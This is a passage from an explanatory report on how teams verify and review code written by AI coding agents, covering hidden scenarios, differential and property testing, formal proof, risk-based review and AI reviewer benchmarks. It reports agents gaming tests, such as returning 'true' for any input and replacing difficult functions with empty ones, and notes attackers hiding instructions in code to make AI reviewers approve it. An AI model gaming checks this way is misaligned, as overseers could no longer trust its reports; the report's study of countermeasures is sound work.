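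The best agent, Claude Opus 5, caught 55.5% of the faulty versions, and GPT-6 Astra caught 50.1%. The other four each caught less than 40%. The agents missed faults mostly because they tested too few combinations. For example, one specification required a command to accept several files, and the faulty version ignored the second. GPT-5.6 Sol's test gave the command only one file, so the test passed. Misunderstanding the specifications was a smaller problem. An average of 88% of the agents' tests passed on the correct program, and programs that the agents wrote from the same specifications passed 82% of the reference tests.

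Egashira and colleagues conclude that agents can build software they cannot verify. This is a little too strong, because the comparison with a perfect score is unfair. The reference tests catch every planted fault only because the researchers dropped any fault that its intended test missed, so we don't know what a human team would score. A coding agent also wrote those reference tests, though it could build on each project's existing ones. Still, a second agent's tests seem to be a cheap but partial check, since Astra's suites cost $2.18 and took about 12 minutes each, but missed half the faults.

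### Scenarios hidden from the agent

An agent can't tailor its code to a test it knows nothing about. *SpecBench* (2026) therefore uses hidden tests to measure how much agents write code to pass the tests instead of doing the task. In each of its 30 tasks, which range from a small parser to an operating-system kernel, the agent gets a specification and some visible tests. The hidden tests combine features that the visible ones check separately. Every leading agent did about as well as possible on the visible tests but worse on the hidden ones, and the gap was larger for smaller models.

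At the shop, the visible tests might check free shipping and discounts separately. A hidden test could then take 10% off an order of 52 euros, which brings it to 46.80, below the free-shipping minimum, and expect a shipping fee. An agent might fail that test because combinations are harder, not because it wrote code just to pass the visible tests. The code would still be wrong, but the gap between visible and hidden test results probably overstates how often agents deliberately take shortcuts.

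StrongDM, which sells software for controlling access to company systems, uses hidden scenarios instead of code review. McCarthy (2026), in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, describes a team of three, founded in July 2025, that works under rules that bar people from writing or reviewing code. The team first relied on ordinary tests, but the agent took shortcuts, such as writing code that returns "true" whatever the input.

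The team then turned to scenarios that describe how someone would use the product from start to finish. It often stores them outside the codebase, where an agent can't rewrite them to match its code. A language model judges the runs, and the team calculates "satisfaction", the share of runs that would probably satisfy the user. To run thousands of scenarios an hour, the team built working copies of Slack, Jira and other services that its product connects to.

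Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software*, compares hiding test scenarios from the coding agent to hiring an outside team of testers, which is expensive but effective. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that the same kind of technology writes and judges the code, so the agent and the judge may have the same blind spots. Hiding a scenario stops the agent from fitting its code to the check, but it doesn't help if the agent and the judge misread a request in the same way.

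A single satisfaction figure can also hide a serious failure. If a team runs 20 scenarios 50 times each and 30 runs fail, satisfaction is 97%. If all 30 failures are in the refund scenario, that scenario fails 60% of the time.

The scenarios also become less secret as the work goes on. StrongDM's agents revise the code until the results are good enough, and they learn something about what the scenarios contain from each result. A team could hold back some scenarios for one final run.

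McCarthy suggests spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on model use, which covers both writing and checking the code. Willison finds the approach far less interesting if it really adds $20,000 a month per engineer. At the shop's illustrative rates, a full day of human review costs 720 euros. McCarthy gives no figures for the faults customers found, so his account is good evidence that a team can work this way, but not that the product is reliable.

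A hidden scenario with a late payment confirmation would catch the double charge, provided the copy of the payment service can take the money and then time out. StrongDM's team built its copies to work with the official software customers use to connect to each service. This compatibility check would probably reveal a badly formatted response sooner than a wrong assumption about when money moves.

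### Comparison with another program

If another program already does the job, it can supply the right answers. Differential testing runs two programs on the same inputs and reports every difference in their outputs. This avoids writing expected results by hand, but someone still has to decide which program is wrong when the outputs differ. Comparing the shop's new payment code with the old version wouldn't catch the double charge, because the old code never retried and the shop wanted the new code to.

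An existing program is most useful as a check when the new one should behave exactly the same way, as in the rewrite of Bun. Sumner wanted to move 535,496 lines from Zig to Rust because the Rust compiler rejects many of the memory errors that kept causing crashes. Over 11 days, he ran about 50 workflows, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. In each workflow, some copies wrote code, others criticised it and another applied the corrections, in a repeating cycle. The model use would have cost about $165,000 at list prices, and he estimates that three engineers would have needed a year.

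On one Linux system, Bun's existing test suite contained 60,624 tests, which made almost 1.4 million comparisons with expected results. The team did not skip or delete any tests, and Sumner checked by hand that they were running.

Two minutes into the first full run, the agents began to undo one another's work in the project's history. Later, when he told them to make everything compile, they replaced difficult functions with empty ones. He dealt with both problems by changing the agents' instructions. For most of the 11 days he monitored the workflows and read their output, so the port wasn't unattended.

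The merged version passed every test on all six platforms but had 19 known regressions, meaning faults in things that had worked before. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, a line in the Zig code both checked a value and added a file to a list. Rust leaves such checks out of the version that users receive, so that version never added the file. The team has fixed all 19 and counts 128 older bugs that the new version no longer has.

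In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, from scratch in early 2026. The project took two weeks, cost just under $20,000 and produced 100,000 lines of code, with nobody actively involved in the coding. Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the agents' working environment. He found existing compiler test suites, used real open-source programs as tests, and added new tests when he saw a new kind of mistake.

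The agents got stuck compiling the Linux kernel because they all hit the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini solved this by writing software that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel worked, the bug was not in the files the new compiler had handled. If it failed, the software recompiled some of those files with GCC and tested again to narrow the search.

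The finished compiler passed 99% of the tests in most suites, but Carlini warns that it is easy to see tests pass and assume the job is done. Regehr (2026), whose research group builds tools for testing compilers, had seen reports that random testing with a tool called Csmith found the new compiler mistranslating 14 of 101 programs. Csmith generates random C programs, and the tester compares how each one behaves when translated by two different compilers. A second tool, YARPGen, computes the correct output itself, and the new compiler got 5 of its 101 programs wrong.

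Regehr used YARPGen to find more failures, shrank each failing program to a few lines and had another agent, Codex, fix the bug. After 11 fixes, overnight runs of about 200,000 programs with each tool found no more errors. If those programs are independent random samples, the error rate on programs of this kind is now below about 1 in 67,000 (3 / 200,000), with 95% confidence. It had been about 1 in 7 for Csmith's programs. He got this result without reading the fixes, but it doesn't cover parts of C that the tools never use.

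Regehr (2026), in *Zero-Degree-of-Freedom LLM Coding using Executable Oracles*, later reported 34 such bugs, without explaining the difference from 11. He argues that the agents would have avoided them by using the two tools from the start.

In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026) saw signs in the code that the agents had aimed to pass tests instead of finding general solutions, and he expected the compiler to do badly beyond its tests. It did at first, but Regehr's repairs suggest that the design was less closely tied to those tests than Lattner feared.

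The established program can be wrong too. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, reported more than 325 bugs and found that every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without any warning. Two correct programs can also give different results. Codex once went badly wrong on a program whose behaviour the C language leaves undefined, and Regehr had to discard its work.

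Agents have made this kind of check much easier to build. An engineer writing for SemiAnalysis had agents write a random tester for ptxas, Nvidia's compiler for graphics chips, and never looked at the tester's code. Within three days he had 40 programs that ptxas mistranslated, though some probably share a cause. Anyone can confirm such a fault by running the failing program, even if nobody has read the tester, but if the tester finds no faults, somebody needs to make sure that it tested anything.

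### Property-based testing

The shop has no second program to compare its shipping fees with, but someone can still state a rule that every answer must obey. Such a rule is called a property, and a tool can look for exceptions to it among thousands of inputs. For example, a larger order should never cost more to ship:

```
for a, b in random_pairs:
    if a <= b:
        assert shipping_fee(a) >= shipping_fee(b)
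```

This would catch the earlier faulty fix that gave free shipping at exactly 50 euros and from 60 upwards, because an order of 55 euros would cost more to ship than one of 50. If the tool picks whole-euro totals from 0 to 100 at random, 9 of the 10,201 possible pairs expose the fault. The chance of picking at least one of them is 59% in 1,000 tries and almost 100% in 10,000.

However, the property misses the shop's original bug, because wrongly charging 4.90 euros on an order of exactly 50 doesn't make a larger order cost more than a smaller one. A property usually checks less about each input than an expected result does, but it covers far more inputs. Writing a property takes a few minutes once somebody has thought of it.

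A property test checking that a customer never pays more than the order total would catch the double charge if the fake payment service sometimes takes the money before timing out.

Agents can also propose properties. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025) describes an agent that does this for Python packages and reports that the agent found diverse bugs with few false alarms. But the agent also decides whether a broken property is a bug, so it can dismiss a real bug that it has misunderstood. A person can reduce that risk with little effort by approving the properties, which are often only one line long.

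Some properties can be checked without knowing what the customer wants. Bun's team constantly feeds generated input to its parsers, the parts that read code and data files, to find faults such as crashes. Sumner reports that 100 billion runs have led to around 15 proposed fixes, which people review. This takes little human time, but it wouldn't show whether a refund is correct.

### Formal proof

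A formal proof covers every possible input instead of a sample. Someone states in a precise mathematical language what the program must do, and software checks each step of an argument that the code does it. This has been far too much work for most teams. The trading firm Jane Street cites seL4, a small operating-system kernel whose 8,700 lines of code took 25 person-years to verify, or about half a day per line. At that rate, the shop's 4,000 lines would take one person around nine years.

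Jane Street told people for 25 years that it wasn't interested in formal methods, but in June 2026 it announced that it was building a formal methods team. Agents have made proofs easier to write, and proofs could reduce the large amount of time its programmers now spend verifying agents' code. A failed proof also gives an agent precise feedback. The announcement is also a job advertisement. It describes plans, not results, and says that models still need human guidance through complex proofs.

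The firm is keeping its other checks. Ron Minsky, who works there, told a 2026 conference that code review remains crucial, according to Antithesis' *Now more than ever* (2026). A research programme that Ammann (2026) sets out for the British agency ARIA would go further, aiming to make AI-assisted verification much faster and apply it far more widely. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* likes the technique but thinks many papers claim too much for it.

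However easy proofs become to produce, a person still has to check what each one establishes. An agent could prove that the payment service returns "ok" at most once per order. That is true of the shop's retry code, which stops at the first "ok", but the proof doesn't establish how much the customer pays.

A better specification requires that the customer never pay more than the order total. But if it also assumes that money moves only when the payment service returns "ok", the proof succeeds even though customers can still pay twice. The proof fails and exposes the double charge when the specification allows for a payment that went through before the timeout.

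*Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) divides the work this way: "let the verifier check the answer; let the human check the question". For the retry code, the question is a two-sentence specification. A specification for all the dollar payments would take longer to read, and somebody would have to settle the refund rule before writing it.

### Gradual release

A team that relies on monitoring and rollback can limit the harm by releasing a new version gradually, starting with a small share of customers. People still have to choose what to monitor and respond when something looks wrong.

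Rare faults take a long time to appear. If a share f of orders triggers a fault, the chance of seeing it at least once in n orders is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Suppose 0.1% of orders time out after the customer has paid, and the shop sends 50 of its 1,000 daily orders through the new code. The chance that at least one customer has paid twice is 63% after 20 days and 95% after 60. If all orders used the new code, the chance would reach 95% in three days, but about one customer a day would pay twice. The gradual release harms fewer customers per day, but the fault takes longer to appear.

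The shop would catch the double charge this way if it compared the payments in its bank account with its orders each day.

When Sumner merged the Bun port, he was confident enough to commit to it but not to release it. Real projects then ran into one of the 19 regressions. A temporary number left in the port had cut the limit on stored file names from 8.4 million to about 270,000. A test would need hundreds of thousands of file names to expose the bug.

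### Deciding what counts as right

| Case | Source of the expected results | What people did | Known faults after the tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bun | Older tests and the old program | Planned and monitored the port, read some of the code | 19 regressions |
| StrongDM | Scenarios, judged by a model | Defined the purpose, scenarios and limits | None published |
| C compiler | Existing test suites, GCC and real programs | Built the test environment and added tests | 11 that Regehr had fixed |

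StrongDM says people define what its software should do and which situations it must handle. Models may draft some of the scenarios, since McCarthy shows a tool for selecting and shaping "synthetic" ones.

The agents on the compiler project, like those on Bun, started with most of the correct behavior already defined, so neither project is a good guide to building a new feature. Lattner points out that no test suite exists yet for a new idea.

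Some qualities of a program are hard to check automatically, even when everyone agrees on what it should do. Regehr lists the overall design, needless complexity, the polish of the interface and parts of security. Carlini's tests did little to measure the quality of the compiler code the agents wrote, which he rates well below an expert's.

An agent can help the shop decide on refunds by listing the questions that the instruction leaves open and working out what each rule would cost. It can then turn the chosen rule into tests, properties or a specification. But it can't look up whether the shop would rather bear exchange-rate losses or pass them on to customers, because nobody has decided. Osmani expects that people will have to supply such requirements for some time, since AI reviewers judge the code that exists and rarely notice a requirement that nobody wrote down.

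The accountant and the programmer might need ten minutes to choose a refund rule before the agent starts. Replacing a wrong rule after other changes depend on it would take much longer.

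## Deciding what people still review

Even with better automated checks, the shop's agents can produce more changes than its reviewers have time to read. The shop can spend most of that time on the most dangerous changes, have people read something shorter than the diff, accept fewer changes, or leave more of the reading to AI reviewers.

### Sorting changes by risk

Osmani would decide how closely a person should read a change mainly by how much damage it could do, but also by how long the code will stay in use and how many people need to understand it. A change to a settings file would get an automated style check and a glance. Payment code would get tests, two different AI reviewers, a security check and a review by the person responsible for that system.

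Danjou also considers how hard a change is to undo. He would automatically merge a routine library update if it passes its checks, and he would spot-check reorganised code. He would save close reading for changes that alter behaviour, affect interfaces that other code relies on, or are difficult to roll back.

Large companies use software to help decide which changes need closer review. Gergely describes Uber's Risk Profiles, which estimate a change's impact and encourage developers to pay more attention to risky changes. AI Engineer's *Building uReview* (2026) covers a talk in which two Uber engineers explain that the company's AI review system also uses risk and complexity to decide what kind of review a change gets.

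Adams and colleagues describe how Meta does this. A machine-learning model scores each change by how likely it is to cause a production incident. Fixed rules exclude sensitive code, such as code covered by financial-reporting law. An AI reviewer then reads the change and accepts it only if it finds no sign of risk and rates its confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher. A change that fails any stage goes to a person.

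By default, a change written by a person qualifies only if its risk score is among the lowest 5%. For approved types of agent task, the limit is the lowest 50%. These are narrow, repeated jobs such as removing unused code, and each type needs a 60-day record with no incidents and few reverts, which helps explain the looser limit. Meta also excludes agent tasks with "test" in their name, to keep people involved in changes to the test infrastructure. However, the AI reviewer classes added tests as a safe kind of change, so tests with wrong expected results could still join the suite without anyone reading them.

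### Forty changes in two hours

Suppose the shop's agents deliver 40 changes overnight and the reviewer has 120 minutes. All the figures are illustrative.

| Kind of change | Number | Chance of a defect | Loss from a defect | Expected loss per change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments and refunds | 3 | 10% | 5,000 euros | 500 euros |
| Ordinary features | 12 | 10% | 500 euros | 50 euros |
| Wording and layout | 25 | 5% | 100 euros | 5 euros |

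The expected loss from all 40 changes is 2,225 euros. If she divides her time evenly, each change gets 3 minutes. Assuming she finds 6% of defects at that speed, compared with 10% in a 5-minute glance, she saves about 134 euros. If she instead spends 40 minutes on each of the three payment changes and finds half their defects, she saves 750 euros but leaves the other 37 changes unread.

Suppose one of the payment changes gets a low score because it is short and looks like a settings change. She reads the other two in full and spends the remaining 40 minutes glancing at eight ordinary features. This saves 540 euros, still four times as much as an even split, but nobody reads the low-scoring payment change, which has an expected loss of 500 euros.

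A score based on size or file names can easily lead to this mistake. Moonwell's faulty price feed, for example, came from a change to only four files. A record of past incidents has a different weakness, since it omits faults that nobody notices. If agents at the shop kept writing wrong refund rules and no customer complained, their changes would look safer every month.

Even a useful score misses many harmful changes. Adams and colleagues give the example of a setting that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. A flagged change is then about 13 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one, but 40% of the harmful changes still go unflagged.

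A reviewer can measure such errors by reading a few randomly chosen low-scored changes. If 2% of all low-scored changes deserve a high score, a sample of 100 has an 87% chance of including at least one of them. Reading one a day would rarely catch a particular bad change in time, but within a few months it would show whether the score is trustworthy.

Meta's system had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged over 331,000. The changes it reviewed were reverted a third as often as other changes and were followed by production incidents a fiftieth as often. The system selects changes it predicts will be harmless, so these ratios don't show that automated review is safer than human review. For a fair comparison, Meta could randomly assign some eligible changes to human reviewers and count the later faults in both groups.

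### Reading the requirement, the plan or the tests

A reviewer can also save time by reading something other than the diff. The requirement is the shortest thing to read. If the shop's instruction for dollar payments doesn't mention refunds, she can see the gap in a minute, before the agent has written anything. A plan takes longer to read but shows more of the work ahead, and Claude Code users often reject plans before the agent starts coding.

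Osmani describes Kun Chen, a former Meta engineer who writes detailed plans, runs 20 to 30 agents at once and ships about 40 pull requests a day, mostly without reviewing the code. An automated check examines each change before it merges. Osmani warns that this method would suit few teams, because Chen works alone and has no old system to maintain.

Neither the requirement nor the plan shows what the agent built. When the agent's tests are the main evidence for that, the reviewer should usually read them first, because a passing test doesn't show that the code is right if the test's expected result is wrong. Expected results are also easy to compare with what the shop wants. Even a reader who has never seen the refund code can tell that a test may be wrong if it expects a refund of 120 dollars on a purchase of 110.

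In the earlier example with slips and misunderstandings, 12 of the 92 changes that passed their tests were defective, ten of them because of a misunderstood requirement. If a reviewer catches six of these ten by reading the expected results, the defect rate among the remaining changes falls from 13% to 7%. Catching one defect in ten by glancing at the diff would lower the rate only to 12%.

Osmani advises reading changes to tests more carefully than changes to code. He bases this on experience and gives no measurements of how well it works.

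Reading the expected results would not reveal the shop's double charge, because the mistake was in the fake payment service. The reviewer has to read that code too. She also has to think of cases the tests miss, and she learns little from them about security or how hard the code will be to modify. If the agent has written hundreds of tests, they may not be shorter than the code.

A team that reads only requirements and results may also gradually lose its understanding of the code. Agarwal and colleagues found that some practitioners worry about this. One wrote, "We are not reviewing the recipe. We are tasting the dish."

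### Limiting what agents submit

The shop could also slow the agents down. In *The Final Bottleneck*, Ronacher argues that when one step becomes much faster than the next, people need to restrict the input. His example is the open-source project Pi, which automatically closes pull requests from people its maintainers don't yet trust. The maintainers also take "vacations" from open-source work.

Closing unsolicited changes protects the maintainers' time, but it also turns away good work from strangers, and many people first join a project by sending such work. Closing them makes the most sense when an unknown contributor can produce a change in minutes and a maintainer needs an hour to judge it.

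A company can instead cap the number of open changes. The average wait is the number of open changes divided by the number finished per day, so if reviewers finish 10 changes a day and the cap is 20, the average wait is at most about two days. Agents have to stop when they reach the cap. The cap doesn't make reviews faster, but fewer changes go out of date while they wait, and programmers have a reason to choose which work they want most.

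Meta limits each type of agent task to between 10 and 2,000 changes a day. This stops one task from flooding the system, but only a limit based on available review time would ensure that people can read the changes.

Osmani wants to refuse individual changes that arrive without a stated purpose, test output and proof that someone ran the code, or that run to thousands of unexplained lines. He also cites a study of 33,707 agent pull requests, about 28% of which merged almost immediately. Agents often abandoned others after subjective feedback. The researchers could use simple signs, such as file types and size, to predict which pull requests would need a lot of reviewing, so a team could send these back before a person reviews them.

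Naming a person who answers for each change can also slow submissions. If the shop's programmer has to explain and defend every change she submits, she will probably start fewer agents. But if her manager still expects 32 changes a day, naming her only determines who gets blamed, so she also needs the authority to hold changes back.

### The case for ending mandatory human review

Monperrus considers it a dead end to let agents write code and still require people to review all of it. He argues that reviewers usually approve an agent's change because it looks right, passes its tests, and would take too much effort to check properly, so their approval gives only the appearance of assurance. As agents write faster, the review queue grows and review becomes more of a formality.

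He thinks agents can serve every purpose of review. They can look for defects in every change without getting tired, enforce the team's conventions, and explain the code whenever a colleague needs it. A separate agent would review each change, and the record would include its reasoning, the test coverage and the security results. People would need to approve only high-risk changes, new architecture, and regulated code for which a named person is legally accountable.

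An AI reviewer may silently approve a defect where a person would express doubt. Monperrus would therefore require several agents, possibly built on different models, to agree. He would also train them to abstain when unsure, and a person would then step in. Writing and reviewing models from the same family may overlook the same security flaw, so he recommends reviewers that specialise in security. He concedes that nobody has fully solved the problem of attackers hiding instructions in code to make an AI reviewer approve it.

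His argument works well against giving every change the same mandatory review. It is much weaker against sorting changes by risk. Sorting also avoids the growing queue, and he partly adopts it. The remaining disagreement is about how many changes people should read.

Monperrus also wants people to review ["changes whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has been given access to"]. This exception may be larger than he expects. The shop's dollar payments would look like an ordinary feature, which he would normally leave to agents, but nobody has written down the refund rule. Somebody has to notice that a requirement is missing before they can apply the exception.

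### What AI reviewers find and miss

AI reviewers have improved quickly. In the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, the share of known bugs caught rose from 47.7% with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 to 71.9% with Claude Opus 5 in July. Opus 5 caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before merging, but only 64.2% of those that people found later. The second figure matters more when deciding whether AI can replace human reviewers, because those bugs had got past whatever review the changes received.

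In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) report much lower figures. They built 584 review tasks from issues that people later fixed in open-source projects, and tested eight review agents with four underlying models. The strongest found about a third of the known defects, while Google's commercial tool, Gemini Code Assist, found 8.1%.

The two benchmarks differ in their bugs, models and scoring, so both results could be right. Since the defects in *CR-Bench-v2* had also reached the merged code, 64.2% is a fairer comparison than 71.9%, but it is still about twice as high. A team therefore can't assume its AI reviewer will catch most bugs, and should test it on bugs from its own history.

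The agents in Yang and colleagues' benchmark mostly read and searched the code. Even Claude Opus 5 ran code in only 9.7% of its turns. Some agents trusted a misleading description or code comment, which is a serious weakness when another agent wrote it.

Yang and colleagues measured how many bugs the agents found, but not how many of the agents' comments were wrong. *CR-Bench* (2026), an earlier paper on the benchmark that Pereira and colleagues used, describes a trade-off in which agents either miss defects or give developers too many unhelpful comments. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that models tend to judge correct code as faulty when they check it against a requirement, and that more elaborate instructions can make this worse.

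Developers also seem to find much of the advice unhelpful. According to *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), they adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI reviewers, a significantly lower share than from people. The AI suggestions they did adopt added more code and complexity than the ones they adopted from people. Developers may reject a good suggestion or accept a bad one, so the adoption rate doesn't measure accuracy.

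Companies report better results for their own tools. At Uber, developers acted on about 67% of the AI reviewer's comments and almost three quarters of the serious ones, according to AI Engineer. Uber's system filters out duplicate and doubtful comments first, which may help explain the better results. Osmani reports Anthropic's claim that its engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings from its AI reviewer as incorrect. Anthropic sells that reviewer, and engineers may not mark every wrong finding.

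Figures for commercial tools also vary widely. Osmani mentions a benchmark in which the review tool Greptile caught 82% of bugs and CodeRabbit caught 44%. But according to a document that Agarwal and colleagues quote, CodeRabbit caught about 82% of planted bugs. These figures mean little without knowing which bugs each test included.

*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) finds that AI reviews often concentrate on different aspects of the code than human reviews do, so people and AI may still work well together. That benefit disappears if people approve code just because the AI flagged no problems, and Gergely hears from developers that some of their colleagues do this.

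### Whether a different model helps

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested one of Monperrus's remedies on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, which contained 150 planted errors. Two separate reviews by Opus together found 42.7% of the errors. One review by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%, or about 21 more errors.

Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did about as well as the mixed pair, with no statistically significant difference. The gain may therefore have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer on these tasks, rather than from its being a different model. Reviews by a weaker model from another company were no better than reviews by the original model. Only a third of the material was code, and one person ran the study, so the results are modest evidence either way.

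*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) suggests that what people should still review also depends on which model wrote the code. GPT-5.5 benefited from reviewing its own drafts, while Claude Opus 4.7 gained little, possibly because it had already caught most of the problems a reviewer could find.

Osmani concludes that teams should combine different review tools, based on a trial in which an engineer ran four commercial ones on 146 pull requests. Of the 617 places flagged, 93.4% were flagged by only one tool, and none by all four. The figures do show that the tools behave differently, but tools that were good at finding serious bugs should often have found the same ones. Either each tool missed most of the bugs that the others found, or many of the findings were not serious bugs.

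Requiring several reviewers to approve each change also increases false alarms. Suppose 20 of 100 changes are defective, and an AI reviewer objects to 70% of the defective changes and 10% of the correct ones. It stops 14 defective changes and 8 correct ones. Adding a second reviewer with the same error rates, making its mistakes independently, would raise these numbers to about 18 and 15. The second reviewer catches about 4 more defects, but someone has to look into about 7 more false alarms. If the two reviewers tend to miss the same defects, the second one catches fewer.

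Giving a second AI reviewer better information may help more than using a different model. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that an AI reviewer without an outside requirement can only check the code against itself. At the shop, a reviewer from any company would need the refund rule to flag code that applies the wrong one.

### Which software suits which approach

Having a person review every change makes most sense for software whose faults can injure people or cause irreversible losses, such as the control software of a medical device. It is also reasonable for a small team that wants everyone to know the code. A team that reviews every change has to limit the number of changes to what its reviewers can read, because otherwise they will approve changes after only a glance.

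Review by risk works best for a large product with many routine changes, a few dangerous ones, and good monitoring and rollback. The online shop is a typical case. It depends on the risk scores, so it suits an established system with a long record of faults better than a new one.

Reviewing only requirements and outcomes works best when mistakes do little harm and are easy to see, as in a prototype or an internal report. It can also work for a large program if an older version and a thorough test suite already define the right behaviour, as they did for Bun. This approach is harder to justify for StrongDM, whose product controls access to company systems, because a security flaw may not affect any outcome that its scenarios check.

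Practitioners disagree about much of this. In their July 2026 study, Agarwal and colleagues used a language model to sort the arguments in 3,100 articles and Reddit threads, then built a theory of how AI affects review. Some writers believe AI review catches real defects, while others complain that it misses important problems and creates false confidence. Writers also expect delays to shrink when teams match review to the risk of each change, and to grow when teams apply a strict rule to every change.

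Agarwal and colleagues conclude that a team's skills and organisation, rather than AI itself, determine whether review gets better or worse. They present this as a theory for others to test. Their sources include companies promoting their own products and possibly texts written by AI, so the study is useful for learning what people argue about, but not for deciding who is right.

### Who answers for an unread change

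Osmani holds that whoever merges a change is responsible for it, because nobody can call a model at three in the morning to repair it. That person is often the only one who has reviewed the change. In the GitHub data that Agarwal and colleagues studied, the developer who started the agent was the only person to review 40.1% of agents' pull requests. The comparable share for human work was 21.5%.

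The rule doesn't work when software merges a change that no person has approved, as Meta's system sometimes does. It is then most sensible to hold responsible whoever decided which changes may skip human review. That person can't answer for every line, but can be responsible for setting the risk threshold, checking a random sample of the changes that pass it, and stopping automatic merges when the sample looks bad.

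Ronacher compares this shift with the textile industry, where individual weavers stopped being responsible for bad cloth and the factory replaced it. The shop could likewise refund a double charge without asking who had read the code, but it would still need someone who understands the payment code well enough to prevent the next one.
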